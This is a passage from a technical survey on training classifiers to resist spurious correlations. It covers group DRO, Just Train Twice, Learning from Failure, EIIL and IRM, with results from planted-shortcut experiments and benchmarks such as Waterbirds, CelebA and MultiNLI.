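where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The result depends heavily on the set. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the worst one may be so implausible that guarding against it costs accuracy for nothing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore allow only mixtures of predefined groups. A mixture gives each group $g$ a weight $q_g$, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average training loss in group $g$, the objective becomes

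$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. For example, if two groups have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, a mixture with 5% of the second group has a loss of 0.195, an even mixture has a loss of 1.05, and the second group alone has a loss of 2.0. For any fixed model, putting all the weight on any group with the highest loss therefore gives a worst-case mixture.

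### The online algorithm

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the maximum over a discrete set of groups as a computational obstacle. An earlier algorithm simply trained on the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, although Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, later had no such trouble with a variant of it. Sagawa and colleagues adjust the weights gradually instead. Each step of their algorithm has four parts:

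1. Draw a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and then draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by $q_g$.

Suppose the two groups with losses of 0.1 and 2.0 hold 95% and 5% of the data, so the average loss is 0.195. The weights start at 0.5 each, and $\eta_q$ is 0.5. After one draw from each group, the first weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.05} = 1.05$ and the second by a factor of $e^{1} = 2.72$. Dividing both weights by their sum gives about 0.28 and 0.72.

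A gradient step on the small group now counts 2.6 times as much as one on the large group. The algorithm also draws both groups equally often, so each example from the small group comes up 19 times as often as one from the large group. An example from the small group therefore has about 49 times the influence of one from the large group. If the losses stayed the same, a second round would move the weights to 0.13 for the large group and 0.87 for the small group. The weights stop moving only when the two losses are equal or one group has all the weight.

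For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, but the algorithm worked well in the experiments and added less than 5% to the running time.

### Zero training loss

A large network can fit nearly every training example. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, however the groups are weighted, so it is near-optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to convergence with both methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. The worst-off group was blond men, who were rare in the training set. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of this group correctly in training but only 41.1% in testing, because they had fitted the training examples without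 learning to recognise other blond men.

The remedy is to stop the model from fitting every training example, either with a much stronger penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. ERM then leaves errors in the small groups, because those errors hardly affect the average loss, while group DRO doesn't. With this regularisation, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three datasets.

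Small groups still generalise worse than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also add a supplement to each group's loss that depends on its number of training examples $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \Big\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" adds a supplement of $C/\sqrt{n}$ to each group's training loss, where $n$ is the number of examples in the group. One of its datasets is Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 examples. With $C = 2$, the best of the values plotted, that group's supplement is 0.27, whereas a group of 3,500 would get 0.03. At $C = 4$, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones. The supplement would not help empirical risk minimisation (ERM), because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

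### Interpolation between groups

The previous section mentioned that a worst-case solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environment losses. To see why, rewrite the problem as minimising a number $t$ subject to $R^e(f) \le t$ in every environment. Under the differentiability and regularity conditions that Arjovsky and colleagues state, the solution comes with multipliers $\lambda_e \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

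$$\sum_{e} \lambda_e \nabla R^e(f) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the gradient of a weighted average. Only environments that attain the maximum have positive weight. Subtracting a fixed baseline from each environment's loss can change the weights but not the argument. (The difference between loss and baseline is an excess loss, which matters more for language models.)

Well-chosen fixed weights cannot always replace group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, but they also construct a non-convex example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a loss of 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the robust problem first.

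The weighted average limits what group DRO can learn from environments. In every mixture of the two countries in the cow example, the background indicates the right animal in 80% to 90% of pictures. With the countries as groups, group DRO minimises the loss in country A, the harder one. Shape and background are equally reliable there, so the classifier gives them equal weight. This helps little in the third country, where the background usually indicates the wrong animal. IRM is designed to extrapolate from the difference between the two countries and discard the background.

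If the groups are instead the four combinations of animal and background, the third country is a mixture of the training groups, with 5% cows on grass, 45% cows on sand, 5% camels on sand and 45% camels on grass. In an equal mixture of the four groups, the background carries no information about the animal, and the lowest possible loss is 0.50, reached by using shape alone. No classifier can have a worst-group loss below 0.50, because its worst-group loss is at least as high as its average loss over the four groups. The shape classifier has a loss of exactly 0.50 in every group, so it is the group DRO solution.

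| Classifier | Loss, background typical | Loss, background atypical | Average loss in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (shape and background) | 0.14 | 1.34 | 0.32 |
| Group DRO (shape only) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Group DRO can remove a shortcut completely when reweighting the groups can balance out the correlation. Zhou and colleagues note more generally that if the groups cover every combination of label and spurious attribute, some mixture of them matches an ideal distribution in which the two are unrelated. This holds only for attributes that someone has named. If most of the cows also stood behind fences, balancing the backgrounds might leave the correlation between cows and fences in place.

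Balancing can also be inefficient when very few examples break the correlation. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) reports a small experiment with three groups: one of 490 examples with no spurious correlation, and two of 490 and 20 examples with opposite spurious correlations. Group DRO avoided the shortcut by balancing the two opposed groups, which put heavy weight on the 20 noisy examples. A competing method also avoided the shortcut by training mostly on the group without the correlation, and it reached a lower test loss.

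### Methods that infer the groups

Group labels can be expensive. For a classifier of toxic comments, someone would have to record every demographic identity that each comment mentions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a model's mistakes instead. It trains an ERM classifier for a limited number of passes through the data and lists the training examples that the classifier gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier on a dataset in which each listed example appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

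The method, JTT for short, assumes that an ERM model learns the shortcut before it fits the exceptions. In the cow example, the ERM classifier misclassifies exactly the 300 pictures with misleading backgrounds. If each of them appears six times, the enlarged dataset has 1,800 misleading examples and 1,700 ordinary ones, so it is almost balanced, with the background right in 49% of cases. If each appears twenty times, the background is right in only 22%, and a classifier could learn the reverse shortcut.

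On average over four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset. JTT's lists of misclassified training examples were fairly crude. On Waterbirds, the worst-off group made up only 19.1% of the list, up from 1.2% of the training data. When Liu and colleagues swapped every listed example for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The benefit seems to come almost entirely from the proportions of the groups in the list rather than from the particular examples.

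Keeping the list fixed also matters. An older method, CVaR DRO, also works without group labels, but at each step it trains on whichever fraction of examples currently has the highest loss. It did worse than JTT on all four datasets. When Liu and colleagues updated their list during the second round of training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% with one every 10.

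Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had earlier proposed training two networks side by side. The first learns the shortcut on purpose. Its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual gradient, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on examples that it already finds easy. The second network learns with the usual loss, but each example has the weight

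$$\mathcal{W}(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the first, biased network's loss and $\ell_D$ the second network's. Suppose the biased network gives a cow on sand a probability of 0.05 of being a cow, and the second network gives it 0.5. The weight is then 0.81. For a cow on grass with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.7, it is 0.13.

This only works if the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. Nam and colleagues tested this with images in which each digit nearly always had its own colour. A network trained to name the digit reached 50% accuracy on images without the correlation, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour reached almost 100% with either kind of training data. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it reduced accuracy substantially only when the easier feature, colour, was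 not the one the network was meant to learn.

When 99.5% of the training images followed the correlation between colour and digit, Learning from Failure raised digit accuracy from 35% to 63%. Group DRO reached 60%, although it had the colour labels. On all four of Liu and colleagues' datasets, JTT had higher worst-group accuracy than Learning from Failure. Both JTT and Learning from Failure have trouble with mislabelled data. They cannot distinguish a camel on sand labelled "cow" from a real cow on sand, so they increase the mislabelled image's weight.

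Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use an ERM model's bias to create environments. Their method, EIIL, keeps this reference model fixed and searches for the two-environment split of the training data that maximises the invariance penalty. It then trains a new model on those environments with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance puts examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. For the cow pictures, the background matches the label in all 1,700 pictures in one environment and in none of the 300 in the other. A background-only classifier with its confidence fitted to the pooled data has an invariance penalty about 150 times as large between these environments as between the two countries. Shape is equally reliable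 in both environments, so the invariant solution is still available. The greater contrast between environments may explain why EIIL outperformed IRM trained with the original, hand-made environments on Colored MNIST.

EIIL depends on the reference model having the right bias. If the model had relied on shape instead, the same search would separate pictures with a clear shape from those with a misleading one, and IRM would discard shape. Creager and colleagues give no guarantee for reference models that rely on both kinds of feature, as ERM models often do. The reference model on Waterbirds relied on both, but EIIL still improved worst-group accuracy by 18% relative to ERM.

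### Badly drawn groups

Developers sometimes have group labels, such as the source of each text, that don't match the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues use an example to show how this mismatch makes group DRO fail. Adapted to pictures of cows and camels, the example has two equally large groups, and half of the pictures in each group have a grass background.

| | Cows among grass pictures | Cows among sand pictures |
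|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 0% |

The difference between grass and sand is 50 percentage points in both groups, and therefore in every mixture of them. Group 2 contains all the camels on grass, which could teach the model to ignore the background, but raising the group's weight also raises the weight of its camels on sand, which reinforce the shortcut.

Group-conditional DRO, the solution that Zhou and colleagues propose, also adjusts weights within each group. From time to time, usually once per pass through the data, the algorithm sorts each group's examples by loss and gives the ones with the highest loss extra weight. For a group with $n_g$ of the $N$ training examples, the fraction that receives extra weight is roughly

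$$\beta \, \frac{N - n_g}{N - \beta n_g}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 0.2$, this is 18% of a group that holds a tenth of the data, but only 2.4% of a group that holds nine tenths. The formula reflects an assumption that exceptions to the shortcut are a small minority in large groups.

Zhou and colleagues divided CelebA into two groups that conflicted in this way. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the proper groups, was 40% for ERM, 46% for group DRO and 83% for group-conditional DRO. Average accuracy fell from 96% with group DRO to 89% with group-conditional DRO. On tweets grouped by dialect alone, worst-group accuracy rose from 36% with group DRO to 48% with group-conditional DRO. With groups from automatic clustering of the same tweets, it rose from 34% to 45%. When the groups were properly drawn, group-conditional DRO performed about as well as group DRO or slightly better.

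### Group labels in the validation data

Methods without group labels in training still need them for tuning. JTT has to choose how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its errors, and Liu and colleagues made these choices by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tried choosing by average accuracy, which needs no group labels:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
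|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The entries are worst-group test accuracies. ERM reached 72.6% and 47.2% when Liu and colleagues tuned it on worst-group accuracy, so plain ERM with group labels for validation did better than any of these methods without those labels. Tuning on average accuracy tends to select longer training and weaker regularisation, which brings back the problem of zero training loss. Zhou and colleagues also chose their models by accuracy on the properly drawn groups, even when they trained on the badly drawn ones.

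The validation set can be small, though someone still has to know which attribute to label. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation examples and 76.0% with half as many. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, make better use of such labels by training on them. They fit a classifier that predicts the spurious attribute, apply it to the unlabelled training data and run group DRO with the predicted probabilities, so a bird in front of both land and water belongs partly to two groups. On CelebA, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with about 1,000 labelled photographs, compared with 88.7% for group DRO with more than 180,000.

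## Classification experiments with planted shortcuts

In collected data, nobody knows exactly which features a model ought to use, so it is hard to say why one training method does better than another. Many experimenters therefore plant a shortcut themselves by choosing a cue, setting how often it agrees with the label in each environment, and reversing the relationship in the test data. A model that relies on the cue does badly on that data, while the performance of a model trained without the cue is a rough estimate of how well an ideal method could do. These experiments test whether IRM rejects an unstable cue when the environments reveal the instability. Because the experimenter creates the environments, the results do not establish whether collected data contain environments that reveal it.

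### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the standard example, Colored MNIST, from handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, but the researchers flipped the label of each image with probability 0.25. They then coloured every image red or green to match its label, and flipped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

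| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The ERM model performed much like a classifier that used only colour, which would get 85% in training and 10% in the test. ERM exceeded 85% in training, which no rule based on colour and digit can do on fresh data, so it had probably memorised some images. IRM's accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's in training and 50 points higher in the test.

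Because of the label noise, the digit's shape predicts the label correctly in 75% of training images, while colour does so in 85%, so a model must use the colour shortcut to reach the lowest training loss. Without the noise, shape would predict the label almost perfectly, and ERM would gain much less from using colour.

Later experiments showed that IRMv1's success depends on choices that would be hard to make without the test data. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Creager and colleagues, 2020) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tuned their settings on the test environment. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original version of the task, but that choosing the model by its performance in the training environments would have selected one with a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero. When they changed the noise rates to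 rates for which their theory predicts false solutions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

Results also depend heavily on how training starts. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tested IRMv1 and eight other methods on Colored MNIST, with five penalty weights each. All nine failed when training started from random weights, even though the researchers used test accuracy to choose the penalty weight and stopping point. Most developers of such methods recommend ordinary ERM training first. This helped, but the results varied erratically with its length, and too much of it could lower test accuracy by more than 20 points. IRMv1 reached 54.0% test accuracy from a random start and 68.9% after ERM training, compared with 72.1% for a network trained only on the digit's shape.

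Zhang and colleagues then took a network that already had the intended solution, having been trained on images without the colour cue, and continued training it on the coloured images with each method's largest penalty weight. Under all six reported methods, the network drifted back towards using colour. This might be due to false solutions or to penalties too weak to enforce the constraint. The earlier two-feature example is consistent with the second explanation, since any finite $\lambda$ leaves some weight on the cue. Zhang and colleagues propose starting from a network that already represents many different features. From there, IRMv1 reached between 66.5% and 69.9%, depending on the variant.

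Even with a planted cue, the experimenter can choose environments that don't help IRM. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two possible colours. One set-up used four environments, each with a single colour per label. The other used two environments, with each label's colours split 60:40 in one and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM in either set-up, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. IRM's result would be expected if the labels had no colours in common, because colour would then determine the label in every environment and there would be no instability to penalise.

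### Shortcuts in text

Experimenters have adapted the design to text by planting words or punctuation instead of colours. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) tests IRM on film-review sentences that end in an exclamation mark or a full stop, depending on the sentiment label. The punctuation did not match the label in 10% of sentences in one training set, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test set. IRMv1 came close to the best possible accuracy with 25% label noise, but when there was no label noise, it was much less accurate than a variant of IRM based on meta-learning.

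*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of this kind. It compares ERM with IRMv1 on three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turned each text into 768 numbers. It stayed frozen, and training changed only one linear layer on top of it. Because ERM and IRMv1 adjusted the same parameters, any difference between them comes from the objective.

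They produced the spurious correlation in three ways:

- **Label-generated cue.** The label determines an extra word, which they inserted before common words such as "the" and "of" throughout the text. In the film task, for instance, the words were "pine" and "ash". The word agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. The training labels had 20% noise.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable in 1% of texts in one environment and 10% in the other, while the hidden variable's effect on the label stayed the same.
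- **Selection bias.** Nothing is inserted. The researchers kept more of the texts in which an existing feature happened to match the label, so that these made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other. The feature was the star rating for book reviews, and the length of the text for news and films (long romances and short thrillers, for example).

In the test data, the cue always pointed the wrong way. Each cell gives the test accuracy of ERM, then that of IRM:

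| Mechanism | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated cue | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

When the correlations in the test data differed from those in training, IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. When the correlations were the same as in training, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate.

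The confounding results are less secure than they appear in the table. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ by comparing the out-of-distribution accuracy of four values, which a developer could not normally do. They write that every IRM setting outperformed ERM in this search, but in their figures for confounding, ERM beat all four settings on all three datasets and at every level of label noise. On news with 20% noise, for example, ERM reached 81.4% and the best IRM setting 78.3%. The search averaged over different strengths of the spurious correlation, which may be why its results differ from the main comparison, but the researchers do not discuss the discrepancy.

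### Label noise and the gap between environments

The same search shows how much the advantage of IRM depends on the quality of the genuine signal. These are the out-of-distribution accuracies for the label-generated cue, with ERM first and IRM at $\lambda = 100$ second:

| Label noise | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2% → 67.6% | 80.7% → 73.3% | 51.6% → 68.5% |
| 10% | 24.8% → 67.1% | 64.5% → 78.2% | 35.0% → 71.6% |
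| 20% | 11.2% → 67.2% | 41.0% → 80.2% | 14.9% → 73.3% |
| 25% | 6.1% → 67.2% | 30.9% → 80.5% | 7.5% → 73.8% |

Noise hardly affects IRM, and its accuracy rises on two of the datasets. ERM relies more on the inserted word as noise makes the rest of the text less useful. On news without noise, ERM beats IRM by more than 7 points, presumably because ordinary vocabulary identifies the topic well enough that the model hardly needs the inserted words. A weaker penalty ($\lambda = 75$) would have brought IRM level with ERM but not clearly ahead. Much of IRM's gain on news therefore comes from noise that the experimenters added.

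Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between the environments while keeping the average strength of the cue fixed. With no gap, IRM has no advantage over ERM. IRM often began to discard the cue with even a small gap, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

The way the penalty is calculated may explain why a wide gap helps. In the earlier two-feature example, the cue was right in 80% and 90% of cases, and the stable feature had the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeded about 18.6. If the cue were right in 84% and 86% of cases, the gradients would be a fifth as large and their squares one twenty-fifth, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 465. A small gap can be enough in principle, but it needs a much stronger penalty and, with limited data, would be harder to distinguish from sampling error.

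### Biographies and actors' names

Inserted words are easy to control, but they are unlike most shortcuts in real text. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments with more natural cues. One used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. The model had to choose between a mostly male profession and a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. It did not receive gender as a separate input but could infer it from names and pronouns.

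Gender and profession are associated in the original data, but the researchers changed the strength of the association by resampling the biographies. Gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of cases in one environment, 80% in the other and 0% in the test data. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because each profession's vocabulary would otherwise have predicted the labels much better than gender did, and they raised $\lambda$ to 1,000.

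IRM raised test accuracy for all ten pairs of professions, and the average rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78%. The gain was larger for the five pairs whose biographies were most alike (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least alike (58.4% to 85.3%). For disc jockeys and paralegals the gain was 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points over three runs. For attorneys and paralegals, the closest pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance. In a single run with six professions, ERM alone reached 70.6% against a chance level of 17%, so gender seems to matter less when the professions are easy to tell apart.

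In the second experiment, the cue had a meaning of its own. The researchers replaced an actor's name in 5% of the training film reviews, using Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. This pairing held without exception in one environment and in 85% of cases in the other. They then tested each model on reviews without a planted name, with the name that matched the sentiment, and with the misleading name:

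| Method | No planted name | Matching name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

The strong penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names, but accuracy fell by about 4 points on reviews without a planted name and from 73.9% to 70.4% on all test reviews. A mild penalty ($\lambda = 10$) raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but removed only about a fifth of the sensitivity. When the names appeared in 25% of training reviews, a medium penalty ($\lambda = 50$) made the model more accurate and less sensitive to the names than ERM did. The best penalty strength therefore depends on how common the shortcut is, which a developer may not know.

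The effect also differed between the two classes. At $\lambda = 100$, the misleading name Morgan Freeman still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, while the misleading name Adam Sandler raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points. These effects partly cancel in the average, which therefore overstates the model's robustness. Grunenwald and colleagues suspect that DistilBERT had already learned unequal associations with the two names.

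### Training the whole network on sentence pairs

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) made the shortcut more natural in stages. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

The first experiment used a toy version of the task in which each "sentence" was a single letter, and an added letter served as the cue. With 25% label noise in training and none in the test, the results matched the theory almost exactly. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% in the test, while IRM scored 75.4% and 100%.

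They next used SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by people. In front of the second sentence they put an artificial marker that indicated the right label in 70% of pairs in one environment and 90% in the other. They trained all of BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, and added no label noise. When the marker was always wrong, ERM still reached 79.2% accuracy and IRM 83.5%, compared with 88.9% for a model trained without markers, so IRM recovered less than half of the loss. There was also less to recover, because BERT can predict about 90% of these labels from the sentences alone, whereas the marker is right in only 80% of cases.

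The last stage used shortcuts that the datasets already contained. In SNLI, certain words in the second sentence, such as negations, predict the label. In MNLI, a similar collection with more varied sources, the first sentence is more likely to imply the second when the two share many words. Dranker and colleagues could not switch these cues on and off, so they trained a deliberately limited model that saw only the cue. They used its predictions to sort the examples by whether the cue was right, wrong or uninformative, then sampled environments in which the cue was right in 70% and 90% of the informative cases.

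| Test examples | SNLI, wording cue | MNLI, overlap cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue wrong | 62.6 → 65.1 | 62.7 → 64.1 |
| Cue uninformative | 84.5 → 82.6 | 85.2 → 83.8 |
| Cue right | 97.4 → 91.4 | 96.7 → 95.4 |

The figures are percentage accuracies for SNLI and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for MNLI, with ERM listed first. Where the cue is wrong, IRM gains 2.5 points on SNLI and 1.5 on MNLI. The MNLI gain could be chance, because the standard deviation of IRM's score across random seeds was 3.9 points. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because human annotators also agreed less often on the SNLI examples where the cue is wrong. On two independent test sets designed to expose such shortcuts, IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

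Dranker and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. IRM did best relative to ERM when most examples contained the cue, the cue was strong and the dataset was large. With smaller datasets and natural cues, ERM usually did better. Some IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy even on their training data, much like the collapse to the zero predictor that Kamath and colleagues describe. A developer can detect such a run from its training accuracy alone and discard it.

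The frozen encoder may explain the contrast with Grunenwald and colleagues, because a network that can change all its weights has more ways to reduce the invariance penalty without dropping the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues name full training as an open question. But the biography experiment also included 25% label noise, whereas the SNLI experiment with the marker included none, and on news without noise the frozen model gained nothing from IRM either. These results therefore do not show how much of the gain full training would remove.

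### Toxic comments and an unplanned stable cue

Adragna and colleagues trained a logistic regression on top of a frozen encoder, without added noise, to recognise toxic comments in Civil Comments, a collection from news websites. In the original data, about 28% of comments labelled as being about Black people are toxic, compared with 11% overall. They sampled training environments in which mention of a given group agreed with toxicity in 80% and 90% of comments, and a test environment in which it agreed in 10%.

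| Group mentioned | ERM, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse people | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM helped for three of the four groups, but accuracy stayed far below the roughly 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate for a model that doesn't rely on the cue. As in Colored MNIST, they used the test environment to choose settings. The errors did become more even. The average gap in error rates between comments with and without a mention of Black people fell from 50 to 30 points.

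To check that the gain came from ignoring the cue, they gave both models an explicit indicator of whether a comment mentioned the group. ERM's test accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points. IRM's fell by about 2 points for three groups and by nearly 6 for neurodiverse people, so IRM still relied on the cue, but less than ERM did.

Adragna and colleagues also tested which feature IRM had used instead. They replaced the encoder with simple word vectors and either summed or averaged the vectors in each comment. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but only the sum grows with the comment's length. With sums, IRM reached 62.3% test accuracy. With averages, it scored 50%, which is chance, in both training and testing. They conclude that IRM had probably learned to use comment length. However, averaged word vectors should still carry some information about insults, so the runs with averages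 may instead have collapsed, as some of Dranker and colleagues' runs did.

If the conclusion is right, IRM behaved consistently with its objective. Length predicted toxicity about equally well in both environments, so the penalty didn't discourage the model from using it, although length doesn't make a comment toxic and the link could easily fail on a site with a strict character limit. The environments revealed only the cue that the experimenters varied. Adragna and colleagues suggest that the sub-forums of a large website might serve as natural environments, because the link between group mentions and toxicity probably differs between them. But they didn't test this, and real sub-forums would also differ in topic, style and the share of toxic comments.

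## Classification benchmarks with labelled groups or domains

Most of the evidence on group-robust training comes from a few shared benchmarks in which every example has a group label, not from experiments in which researchers planted a shortcut of their choice and built the environments around it. Sagawa and colleagues used three of these benchmarks, and later researchers have tested their methods on the same data.

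| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or do neither? | Negation word in the second sentence | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation |

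The three shortcuts differ in origin and strength. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of the training birds of each kind on the matching background, so the background alone predicts the label for 95% of them. The other two correlations were already in the data, and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report their strength in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. "Not blond" is therefore the better guess for either gender, and using gender only makes a model less likely to label a man blond. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others, but only 7% of all pairs contain such a word.

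Worst-group accuracy can depend on very few test examples. According to *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), the CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

### Group DRO compared with ERM

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. Both models were already pretrained on general data. The researchers compared ordinary training to convergence with the two remedies for zero training loss, which were an ℓ2 penalty on large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as usual and early stopping after one pass through the data for images or three for text. These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

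| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
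| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

(On MultiNLI, strong ℓ2 penalties gave similar or worse results than no penalty.)

Comparing ERM and group DRO row by row exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. With early stopping on Waterbirds, the gap is 79 points, but much of it arises because early stopping lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%. Someone who cared about the worst group would not train an ERM model that way, so it is fairer to compare each method's best result on each dataset. Group DRO still shows large gains in this comparison, raising worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 86.0% on Waterbirds, from 41.1% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 66.0% to 77.7% on MultiNLI.

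Sagawa and colleagues also ran a wider search, in which they chose each method's settings by validation accuracy and added the supplement for small groups. This gave gains of 28, 41 and 11 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

In the first row of the table, both methods fitted the Waterbirds training set perfectly, yet group DRO did 17 points better on the worst group. This gain is unexpected under the zero-training-loss argument, and there was almost no gain on the other two datasets. Two networks with the same training loss can still generalise differently, so the frequent sampling of small groups during training may have affected how the final network generalised.

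Group DRO also tolerated imperfect groups. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for training with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

### Balancing the data

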